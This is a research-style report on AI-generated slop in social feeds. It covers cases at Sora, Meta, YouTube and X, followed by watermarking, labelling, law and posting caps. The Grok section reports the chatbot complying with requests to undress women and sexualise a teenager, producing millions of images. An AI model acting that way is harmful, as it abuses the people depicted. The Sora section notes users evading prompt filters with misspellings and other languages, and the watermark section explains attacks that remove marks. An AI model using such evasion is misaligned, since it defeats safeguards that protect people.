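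Neither law expressly requires a provider to look for ordinary spammers among its customers or to warn platforms about them. A fake picture of a miniature cow is legal, so a platform doesn't have to remove it, and the provider whose AI generated it meets the transparency rules by marking it as AI-generated. A very large platform would have to consider such pictures only if they contributed to one of the systemic risks.

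New EU rules on defective products will somewhat broaden liability for injuries. They cover products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and provide compensation for death, injury and damage to property or data. Someone who gave up prescribed medicine because of an AI-generated advertisement might have a claim against the model provider, but would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. That would be difficult if the model had written the advertisement exactly as the seller asked.

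## What changes when the model's maker also runs the feed?

A company that runs both the model and the feed receives the prompt, generates the output, chooses who sees it and records how they react. It therefore can't object, as model providers often do, that it can't see where its outputs go or that someone else controls how far they spread, at least for posts on its own service. It can also change either the generator or the ranking, whichever is the easier way to prevent a harm.

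OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI have all put their own generators inside services where people share the results. The harm that followed and the speed of the companies' responses varied widely.

### OpenAI's Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, by invitation, for Apple devices in the United States and Canada. Its feed showed short videos that users generated with OpenAI's Sora 2 model. In *Sora 2*, the post announcing the app, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed", meaning one optimized through reinforcement learning to capture people's attention. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel their lives were better for using Sora. If they didn't, he promised, OpenAI would change the service or, if that failed, close it.

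When OpenAI launched Sora, it said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed". The feed favoured people the user already followed and videos likely to inspire the user to make one. But OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals the feed might use, along with the author's follower count and past engagement. It also excludes low-quality videos whose main purpose is "engagement bait". Sora therefore did use engagement, but it prioritised one kind, making another video.

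That priority may have discouraged passive scrolling, but it also encouraged copying, and a "remix" feature made copying easy. A kind of post with five times the ordinary reach levels off at 37.5% of posts produced when half the copies fail. If remixing cut failures to one in ten, its share would level off at 87.5%.

Some Sora users wanted to copy other people's videos. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Some viewers asked for prompts and techniques, while others warned, "Protect your prompt, people will steal it." Some accused remixers of theft. Commenters also shared ways around the prompt filters, such as misspellings, emojis and other languages. The study covered only videos with at least ten comments, so it can't show how common any of this was.

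In October 2025, Sora users could generate 30 free videos a day. Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4* (2025) reports that OpenAI began selling ten more for $4, and that Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable". OpenAI later cut the free allowance to six a day because demand was overloading its processors, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro*. The limits saved computing power, but the price would hardly have deterred a bulk producer, because at $2 per thousand views, a video with 500,000 views would earn $1,000, enough to buy 2,500 videos at 40 cents each.

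The most visible early problem was videos of dead public figures. OpenAI let living users decide who could put them in a video, but this control didn't cover people who had died. Users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things, and the videos spread across other social networks. King's daughter and Robin Williams's daughter publicly asked people to stop making videos of their fathers.

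OpenAI blocked new videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on 16 October, 16 days after Sora's launch, following a complaint from his estate. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that the company saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but thought estates should have ultimate control. OpenAI's feed rules later excluded dead public figures whose likenesses it did not allow to be used.

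On 23 March 2026, OpenAI restated its safeguards in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The next day it announced it would close Sora, and the app shut down on 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora cost about $1 million a day while its users fell from about a million to 500,000. If the cost stayed the same, that was about $2 a day for each remaining user.

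Staff also worried that low-quality engagement videos would damage OpenAI's brand, so slop may have contributed to the decision to close the app. But OpenAI did not present the closure as keeping Altman's promise about users' lives. Closing the app stopped new videos but did not remove copies that people had already posted elsewhere.

### Meta's Vibes and the Instagram image feature

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos inside its Meta AI app, about a week before Sora, according to Fortune (2025). Much less is publicly known about how Meta ranks videos in Vibes or what has spread there. Critics said Vibes lowered the quality of feeds. When OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* noted that Vibes was apparently still running and that users were abusing it.

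In July 2026, Meta faced a different objection, about consent. On 7 July it introduced an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let people generate pictures of any adult with a public Instagram account by tagging that account. Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* reports that Meta suggested uses such as birthday cards and memes about group trips.

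Meta did not notify the people whose likenesses others used, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta also turned the feature on by default, so anyone who objected had to find the setting and opt out. Privacy advocates and SAG-AFTRA, the American film and television performers' union, protested.

Meta withdrew its AI image feature on 10 July, three days after launch. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Meta's stated intent was "to provide a useful creative tool" and give people control. People objected to what the tool allowed rather than to a particular viral picture, so the episode is weak evidence about feeds. But Meta could remove the capability from its own generator without finding and judging each picture. It could not have done this if people had used another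 company's model.

### Veo inside YouTube Shorts

Google owns YouTube and has put its video generator, Veo 3, into YouTube Shorts. Li and Banks describe this as an attempt to make creation even more "effortless". They also note that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, called "managing AI slop" a priority for 2026. So Google is making AI videos easier to produce while trying to keep the worst of them off the same service.

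YouTube removed 130,000 low-quality channels in six months, according to 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times article. Google's researchers looked for signs of bulk production, such as upload speed and repeated templates, instead of judging videos one by one. Some experts worried that this method would also catch honest creators who post a lot. YouTube replied that it has protections for people who use AI tools legitimately.

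The article argues that many companies are now cleaning up slop from their own tools. That may be true of YouTube, but the removal figure doesn't establish it, because people also upload videos made with Sora, KlingAI and other generators. Restricting Veo would have made little difference to spam if it had produced 2% of the videos on the removed channels, but if it had produced half, Google would have been supplying much of what it later had to remove. Google is in a good position to count the Veo videos because it has access to records from both Veo and YouTube.

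Kapwing classed 21% of the Shorts shown to its test account as AI-generated, but it did not count videos made with Google's model separately, so the figure also can't show whether YouTube favours the output of its owner's model.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned X at the time of these events. Grok has a public account on X, and anyone could reply to another person's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change. Grok would then post the altered picture publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, after which interest grew sharply.

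Between then and 8 January, Grok generated more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of them, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. They had AI models classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including images of men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The Center counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so its total may include some pictures that people had requested of themselves. But even the lower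 estimate of 1.8 million is far more than the 43,000 sexual videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023.

The requests were easy to imitate because users made them in public replies on X. A reader could see both the request and its result, then repeat it with a small change. Sora's users, by contrast, had to ask one another for prompts. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post, and at least a quarter of all mentions asked for an image. Under one teenager's picture, users made a series of requests to mock or sexualise her, and Grok complied with every one that Bouchaud documented.

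Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of Grok's images and found that about 8,500 users had requested them, an average of 2.4 each. This suggests that the images came mainly from many imitators rather than a few bulk producers, though a partial sample understates how many images each person requested. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

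These studies counted the images Grok posted, not how many people saw them, so they can't show whether X's ranking spread the sexualised ones further. On 6 January, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and other events may have caused some or all of the surge.

On 8 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. X restricted the feature further on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X said nobody could now ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate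 app and website continued to generate sexual images in private.

Regulators in several countries opened investigations. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, is examining whether X failed to protect users from illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, but must first let X respond to any provisional finding. The investigation doesn't cover xAI because of the scope of the Online Safety Act, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*. The Act therefore treats the model's maker separately from the platform, even when one company owns both.

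In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and extended an existing investigation into X's recommendations (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). PPC Land reports that the extension covers X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok, so the same family of models may be both generating posts and choosing which ones people see.

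### How much control the companies had

OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that it could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. The table's entries for Meta and Google are inferences from how their tools work, since a company that runs a generator inside its own app can normally record which user requested each output.

| Service | Did the feed rank by engagement? | Could the company trace an output to its prompt and account? | How quickly did it act? |
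|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Partly, with priority for videos likely to inspire new ones | Very likely | 16 days to block videos of King |
| Vibes | Unclear | Very likely | No comparable restriction known |
| Instagram image feature | Partly, if people posted the pictures on Instagram | Very likely | 3 days to withdraw it |
| Veo in Shorts | Partly | Very likely for Veo, but not for other companies' tools | No single date; YouTube removed 130,000 channels in six months |
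| Grok on X | Largely | Yes, and outsiders could often see the link too | 8 days to restrict it to paying users, 14 to restrict everyone |

OpenAI, Meta and X all tightened their rules after public complaints, though each could have foreseen the problem from its own product. X had especially clear warning. Bouchaud found that common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini", which software can easily detect. During the surge, Grok averaged about 490,000 images a day, including, by the lower estimate, at least 200,000 sexualised images of women. Earlier restrictions could have prevented many of them.

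OpenAI could stop Sora from generating videos of King, but it couldn't remove copies from TikTok or Facebook. YouTube can change how far a video spreads, but it can't stop another company from generating it. The objection about distribution is therefore still partly valid once an output leaves the company's service, but very weak before that.

### The companies' defence and the conflict of interest

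The companies present these products as new creative tools, and many people did enjoy them. Commenters on Sora praised inventive videos, and Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* reports that 70% of returning users made something themselves. That figure comes from the Sora team by way of a venture capital firm, and it doesn't show whether the videos were worth making. Still, a ban on integrated generators would deprive many people of a harmless pleasure to prevent abuse by others.

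User demand is a weaker defence. Sora lost half its users, and *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) concludes that platforms have overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI. Grok's image editing was popular, but the people who asked for the pictures were usually not the people in them. High demand can't justify a tool when the people with the most to lose have no say in how it is used.

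The companies also point to their safeguards. OpenAI checked prompts and finished videos, and X told TechSpot (2026) that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Punishing those users is reasonable, but the company is still responsible, because Grok made the pictures and posted them from its own account, which doesn't happen when someone uploads a picture they already have.

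Critics reply that a company has little reason to restrict a tool that brings it users, engagement or subscriptions. Lawfare objects that Musk began charging for Grok's image generation instead of taking it offline until it had better safeguards. Charging may discourage abuse by making users easier to identify, and the number of images did fall. But charging also let X earn money from a feature that users could still misuse.

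A company that runs both the model and the feed can also have reasons to limit generation. Every Sora video used scarce computing power, so OpenAI had a financial reason to want fewer of them, and it cut the free allowance by 80%. Camille François, a researcher at Columbia University, warned in the article that 凤凰网 summarised that a platform full of slop can also lose users. The conflict is likely to be worst when generation is cheap, engagement is profitable and the people harmed are not the ones paying.

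An integrated company also controls much of the evidence about its own conduct. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, from researching AI-generated sexual images on the platform. Outsiders could count many of Grok's images because it posted them publicly, but they have no similar way to count the images that people generate privately in Grok's app.

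## Do watermarks, provenance records and labels help?

To label a post as AI-generated, a platform first has to find out how it was made. It can ask the person who posted it, look for a mark left by the AI tool, or judge from the material itself. Creators have a reason not to disclose that they used AI, since disclosure reduced TikTok creators' likes by 7% to 8% in the study by Carney and colleagues. Platforms and lawmakers have therefore come to rely on two kinds of mark. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, and a watermark is a signal hidden in the picture, sound or text.

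### Provenance records

The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and Nikon. The public name for C2PA records is Content Credentials.

A generator that follows the C2PA standard records facts about each picture it makes, such as which tool made it. It then calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel does. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key and attaches the result to the file. Anyone can use software to recalculate the hash and check the signature against the company's public key. If both match, the record is genuine and nobody has altered the picture since. An editing program that supports C2PA adds each change to the history and signs the new version.

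A provenance record is very hard to forge, but it is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file has no record. Platforms also re-encode uploads to save space, which removes the record unless they copy it over. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that cropping an AI-generated video, or just saving it to a laptop before uploading it, was enough to remove the record.

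A missing record therefore proves nothing. C2PA is much more useful to a news photographer trying to prove that a picture is real than to a platform trying to catch someone passing off a fake. It may not help much with coordinated spam either. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the records on Claude's files contain nothing that identifies the user, so a platform couldn't use them to link a hundred accounts to one operator.

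### Watermarks

An image watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. In a simple version, the generator takes an image of a million pixels and makes half of them one step lighter and the other half one step darker, following a secret random pattern. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so nobody would notice the change. A detector that has the pattern compares the average brightness of the two halves. The watermark creates a gap of 2 steps, whereas in a picture without one, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.1. If heavy compression removed 90% of the pattern, the gap would shrink to 0.2, which is hard to tell from chance.

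More advanced watermarks use neural networks to hide the signal (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025). OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) lists methods that can still destroy these watermarks while leaving the picture looking much the same, including strong compression and "regeneration attacks", which reconstruct the picture without the hidden signal.

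A text watermark is a pattern in the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time and often has several good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", "overcast" and "grey" might work equally well, and a random number normally settles the choice. In the method that Anthropic adopted from Google DeepMind, that number comes from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise them afterwards.

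In a simplified version of the test, the key gives each of two equally likely words a number between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the higher number. The numbers change with the preceding words, so neither word has an advantage in the long run. But the numbers of the chosen words will average two-thirds, compared with one-half in text written without the key. Unmarked text would reach an average of two-thirds by luck about once in 30 times after 10 choices, but less than once in 100 million times after 100. Other methods make a secret, constantly changing set of words more likely, and the detector checks whether a text contains more of them than chance would explain.

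A text watermark works only where the model has more than one good option for the next word. Only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and much computer code is just as constrained. If Claude only corrects someone's punctuation, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detected. Rewriting every word removes the watermark.

Short texts are also hard to watermark. An expert who co-chaired the drafting of the European Union's code on marking said that watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The caption "Made it with my own hands!", which helped a picture of Jesus as a crab spread on Facebook, has six words.

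Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can recognise text from Claude but not from other companies' models. It also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

### Detectors with no mark to look for

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch off any marking it adds. To catch that material, a platform needs a detector that looks for typical signs of AI, such as subtle errors in images or phrases that models overuse in text. Anthropic's examples include "this isn't X, it's Y" and unusually frequent use of the word "quietly".

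These signs change as models improve and people learn to avoid them. OCPL reports that image detectors can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar newer models. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images scored 55% when AI had changed part of a real photograph. The deck picture that fooled carpenters on the Facebook page DIY & Crafts was an altered photograph of this kind.

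The reliability of a flag also depends on how common AI material is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a fifth of 10,000 posts are AI-made, it correctly flags 1,800 and wrongly flags 80, so about 96% of its flags are right. If only one post in fifty is AI-made, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 98, so only about 65% are right. Catching every AI-made post would raise this only to 67%, but wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the other posts would raise it to 95%. The same detector could be good enough for a music service where half of new tracks are AI-made, but unfair to users on an amateur photography forum where few images are.

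False alarms are already a problem in China, where platforms have to label posts they suspect are AI-made. Digital artists there have had so many works flagged as "may contain AI" that some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that a person made their work, according to OCPL.

### From the model to the viewer

A label based on a mark works only if the model marks the output, the file keeps the mark, the platform reads it, and the viewer sees the resulting label. The label then has to affect either the viewer or the post's ranking. If each of the first four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, viewers see a label on about 41% of AI-made posts.

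Auditors have tested this chain by uploading AI-generated files and counting how many the platforms labeled. In 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was AI-generated, and its notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025). Larger audits have also found many gaps.

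| Audit | What the auditors uploaded | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, posted on the same five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Marked files from AI tools, posted on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 61% overall |

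The last row comes from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten popular generators. Labelling seems to be improving. Every platform except Instagram did better in Indicator's second audit than in its first, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all four platforms they studied now apply some labels automatically. But the three audits used different tools and platforms, so the rise from 33% to 61% doesn't reliably show how fast labelling is improving.

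These tests are also easier than real life, because the auditors weren't trying to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts by searching for keywords related to AI and to risks such as election interference, and experts examined 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes (realistic fakes that could pass as genuine). The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The experts counted fakes made with any technique, including ordinary editing software, so some of the unlabelled ones may not have involved AI.

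Some failures have simple technical causes. Meta's AI app marked its images with a data field from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently didn't check that field. OpenAI and Google used C2PA instead. Platforms also commonly strip the marks after upload, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, so a labelled video that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may no longer carry a mark.

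Platforms could fix these problems, but they may have little reason to. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore blames them for the failure of labelling so far, arguing that AI video brings them more engagement. But YouTube has recently become stricter. Tech Economy reports that it now labels realistic AI video that its systems detect, even if the creator doesn't disclose it, and that creators can't remove the label from videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or shown by C2PA data to be fully AI-generated. These rules wouldn't have caught the ghost-creator network, which used human presenters.

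### What labels do to viewers

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested how viewers respond to labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online, with either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to engage with the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

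Labels of all kinds lowered belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If belief followed a bell curve, the second figure would put the average person who saw a label at about the 40th percentile of those who didn't. The effect varied with the wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34.

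The effect on engagement was smaller. On average, labels made people slightly less willing to share or like a post, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated made little difference. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found no effect on how much people said they would engage. These findings rely on people's predictions of their own behavior, which may explain why they differ from the drop in likes that Carney and colleagues measured on TikTok.

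Every image in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, so believing them less was always an improvement. In ordinary feeds, people also use AI images to illustrate true claims, and real photographs can mislead when their captions are false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore showed 1,354 Europeans and Americans all four combinations of true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

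Participants tended to treat the label as a sign that the claim was false. This helped them reject false claims paired with AI-generated images, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people in the two groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing, and a difference this large would occur by chance almost 5% of the time. The drop is too small and uncertain to prove that labels do net harm, but the experiment provides no evidence that labels make people think harder about whether a post is true.

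Studies of text have also found that labels make people trust true material less. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. People seemed to assume that AI had produced the whole article with no human involvement.

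*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* describes a British experiment in which an AI label lowered readers' accuracy ratings of an article about universal basic income by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The label also made readers less interested in the policy, though no less likely to support it. The drop in accuracy ratings was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so the effect may fade as the technology becomes more familiar.

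The Debrief describes an experiment with science posts in which an AI label made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible, the opposite of its purpose. Most other studies found that labels lowered belief in false claims as well as true ones, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The boost that labels give to unlabelled images also matters when platforms label only some fakes. In the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, where half of the AI images had labels, the drop for labelled images was 0.27 standard deviations and the boost for unlabelled ones was about a fifth as large. If both effects stayed the same in a real feed, they would cancel out when one fake in six had a label, and labelling fewer than that would make the average fake more convincing. Instagram labelled about one upload in seven in Indicator's March 2026 audit.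 This comparison is probably too pessimistic, since viewers who rarely see labels are less likely to draw conclusions from a missing one, but it is a reason to worry about labelling that misses most fakes.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and China have all made some marking compulsory, but they differ in what they require of platforms.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That extension has expired, and providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

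A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the rules. The European Commission completed it in June 2026, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. It has about 190 signatories, including Anthropic.

Article 50 also requires anyone who makes a deepfake with an AI system to label it visibly, unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Someone who shares a fake for fun may therefore not have to label it, but a content farm would find it harder to claim the exemption.

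The AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked, but it doesn't require platforms to read the marks. The Digital Services Act lists "prominent markings" on deepfakes among the ways that very large platforms can reduce systemic risks, but they may choose other measures. Platforms therefore have considerable freedom over whether to show users that content is AI-generated.

California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026. The Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden marks in their output, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. It does not cover text. A 2025 amendment added duties for large platforms from January 2027, including looking for standard provenance data, showing users what it contains and not knowingly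 removing it. If platforms comply, this would address the loss of provenance data that the audits found after upload.

China's rules go furthest. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put hidden data in all AI-generated material and a visible label on anything that might confuse the public. Caixin Global (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Douyin and other large companies had introduced labels or detection tools to comply. Users must declare AI material when they post it. Platforms must check for the hidden data and label any post that contains it, that the user declares as AI material, or that a detector flags as suspicious. A user can ask a provider for a version without the visible label, but the provider must keep a log for at least six months and leave the hidden data in place.

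After nearly ten months, OCPL found many exceptions in practice. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina puts visible labels on the output of free users but not of paying customers. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove labels. China's internet regulator reported clearing 960,000 problematic items, not all of them AI-generated, in one two-month campaign. That is about 16,000 a day, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. The rules also set no measurable standard for how much AI material a platform has to detect. China's experience suggests that even a law covering every step in the chain will miss a lot of AI material if people have good reasons to avoid labels.

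### Origin, quality and reach

Even perfect labels would show viewers only how a post was made. Mark Lawrence I Garilao's kitten cartoons would get the same label as the fake coup in Paris, while a lie typed by a person would get none. The users Li and Banks studied often distinguished good AI material from slop, but an "AI-generated" label doesn't make that distinction. A label would have helped the people who congratulated strangers on AI-generated cakes, but viewers don't need one to recognise that an image of Jesus made of shrimps is fake.

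Labels also have little effect on the feedback loop unless they change how far posts spread or what they earn. Among misleading posts on X, AI-generated fakes had a relative reach of 1.4. If producers copied a kind of post with that reach, it would grow from 1% of output to more than half in 14 months. If labels reduced its views by 7.5%, about as much as disclosure reduced likes on TikTok, its relative reach would fall to about 1.3 and the same growth would take 18 months. If only a third of the posts had labels, it would take 15 months.

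A platform can have a much larger effect by using the information itself, for example to decide what to recommend. Snapchat has said it will stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, according to Hutchinson. But the more a label reduces a producer's views or pay, the more reason the producer has to remove it. If a platform halved the reach of labelled posts but labelled only a third of them, the average relative reach in this example would still be about 1.17, so the posts would keep spreading, and the unlabelled ones would spread fastest.

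## Do limits on volume, pay and recommendation help?

Even if platforms cannot reliably tell viewers how a post was made, they can limit what people gain from mass-producing posts. They can cap how much an account publishes, stop recommending its posts, stop paying it, or remove it.

### Caps on volume

A rate limit caps how many posts an account can publish in a given time, which leaves fewer posts for the feed to select from. If engagement follows a bell curve, the most engaging of 1,000 posts is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the most engaging of 10 is about 1.5 above. If engagement and quality also have a weak negative correlation of −0.2, cutting an account from 1,000 posts to 10 raises the expected quality of its most engaging post from 0.65 standard deviations below average to 0.31 below.

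A producer who opens 100 accounts and posts 10 times from each has 1,000 posts again, and the cap's benefit disappears. The platform therefore needs to identify accounts run by the same producer. Suppose it links 90 of the 100 and makes them share one cap. The producer can now post 110 times and should get 89% fewer hits, but the best post will still be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Caps reduce the number of hits much more than they reduce how extreme the biggest hit is. Cutting a whole platform's uploads from 100 million to 1 million would lower its typical top post only from 5.7 to 4.9 standard deviations above average.

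Caps also make each account worth less. A producer who pays $7.50 per clip and earns $1,000 from one clip in every 100 makes an average profit of $2.50 a clip. An account that can post 1,000 clips before the platform closes it is worth $2,500, but one that can post only 10 is worth $25. If a convincing new account costs more than $25 to set up, perhaps because the platform asks for identity documents, the producer loses money. Caps should therefore work best where new accounts are expensive.

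The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author since January 2026, according to Gault (2026). On 1 October 2026, it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls these limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

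The cap is mainly meant to protect volunteer moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. AI has also made bad papers slower to spot. According to Data & Society, moderators who once skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day now have to read more carefully because fluent writing no longer indicates good work.

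Despite its author cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, close to the average monthly growth of about 3.7% over the previous year.

One month is too short to judge the cap, but the total gives some evidence of its likely effect. If 500 people had each been submitting 10 papers a month, the cap would have cut their total from 5,000 to 1,000. That drop, about a tenth of September's submissions, should have been visible. Perhaps few papers came from people over the limit, or October is normally a busier month. Some authors may also have found a way around the cap. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.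 Ten people taking turns can submit 20 papers a month.

That makes the cap hardest on people who work alone. Avasthi (2026) argues against it on the grounds that researchers who use AI tools and laboratory automation can now get from a question to a result in days, and that arXiv is limiting science to what its volunteers have time to check. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. A fairer cap might start low for new authors and rise as moderators accept their work, though this would favour established researchers.

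Looser caps hardly affect bulk producers. In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, which still allows more than 1,000 books a year from one account. Model providers' caps on generation have a similar weakness. OpenAI's free allowance of six Sora videos a day, or 42 a week, was close to the output of a typical slop producer in China. A producer who reached the limit could pay for more or switch to another company's model.

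### Removing channels and tracks

Removal ends an account's reach, and platforms report large totals. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. That total includes duplicates and other kinds of spam as well as AI music. It also doesn't show how often people played the tracks, so removing them may have made little difference to listeners.

YouTube's best-known removals involved far fewer accounts but much larger audiences. In January 2026 it closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). The 278 slop-only channels that Kapwing identified had 63 billion views, more than 13 times as many.

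Google describes a system for finding smaller operations in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026). The system looks for clusters of accounts that one person or script seems to control. According to the paper's abstract, it closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months. The abstract doesn't name the platform, but the number of channels matches the figure in news reports about YouTube. The average cluster had only 2.6 channels. Either most of these operations were tiny compared with Caleb Chan's network of more than 100, or the system found only parts of larger ones.

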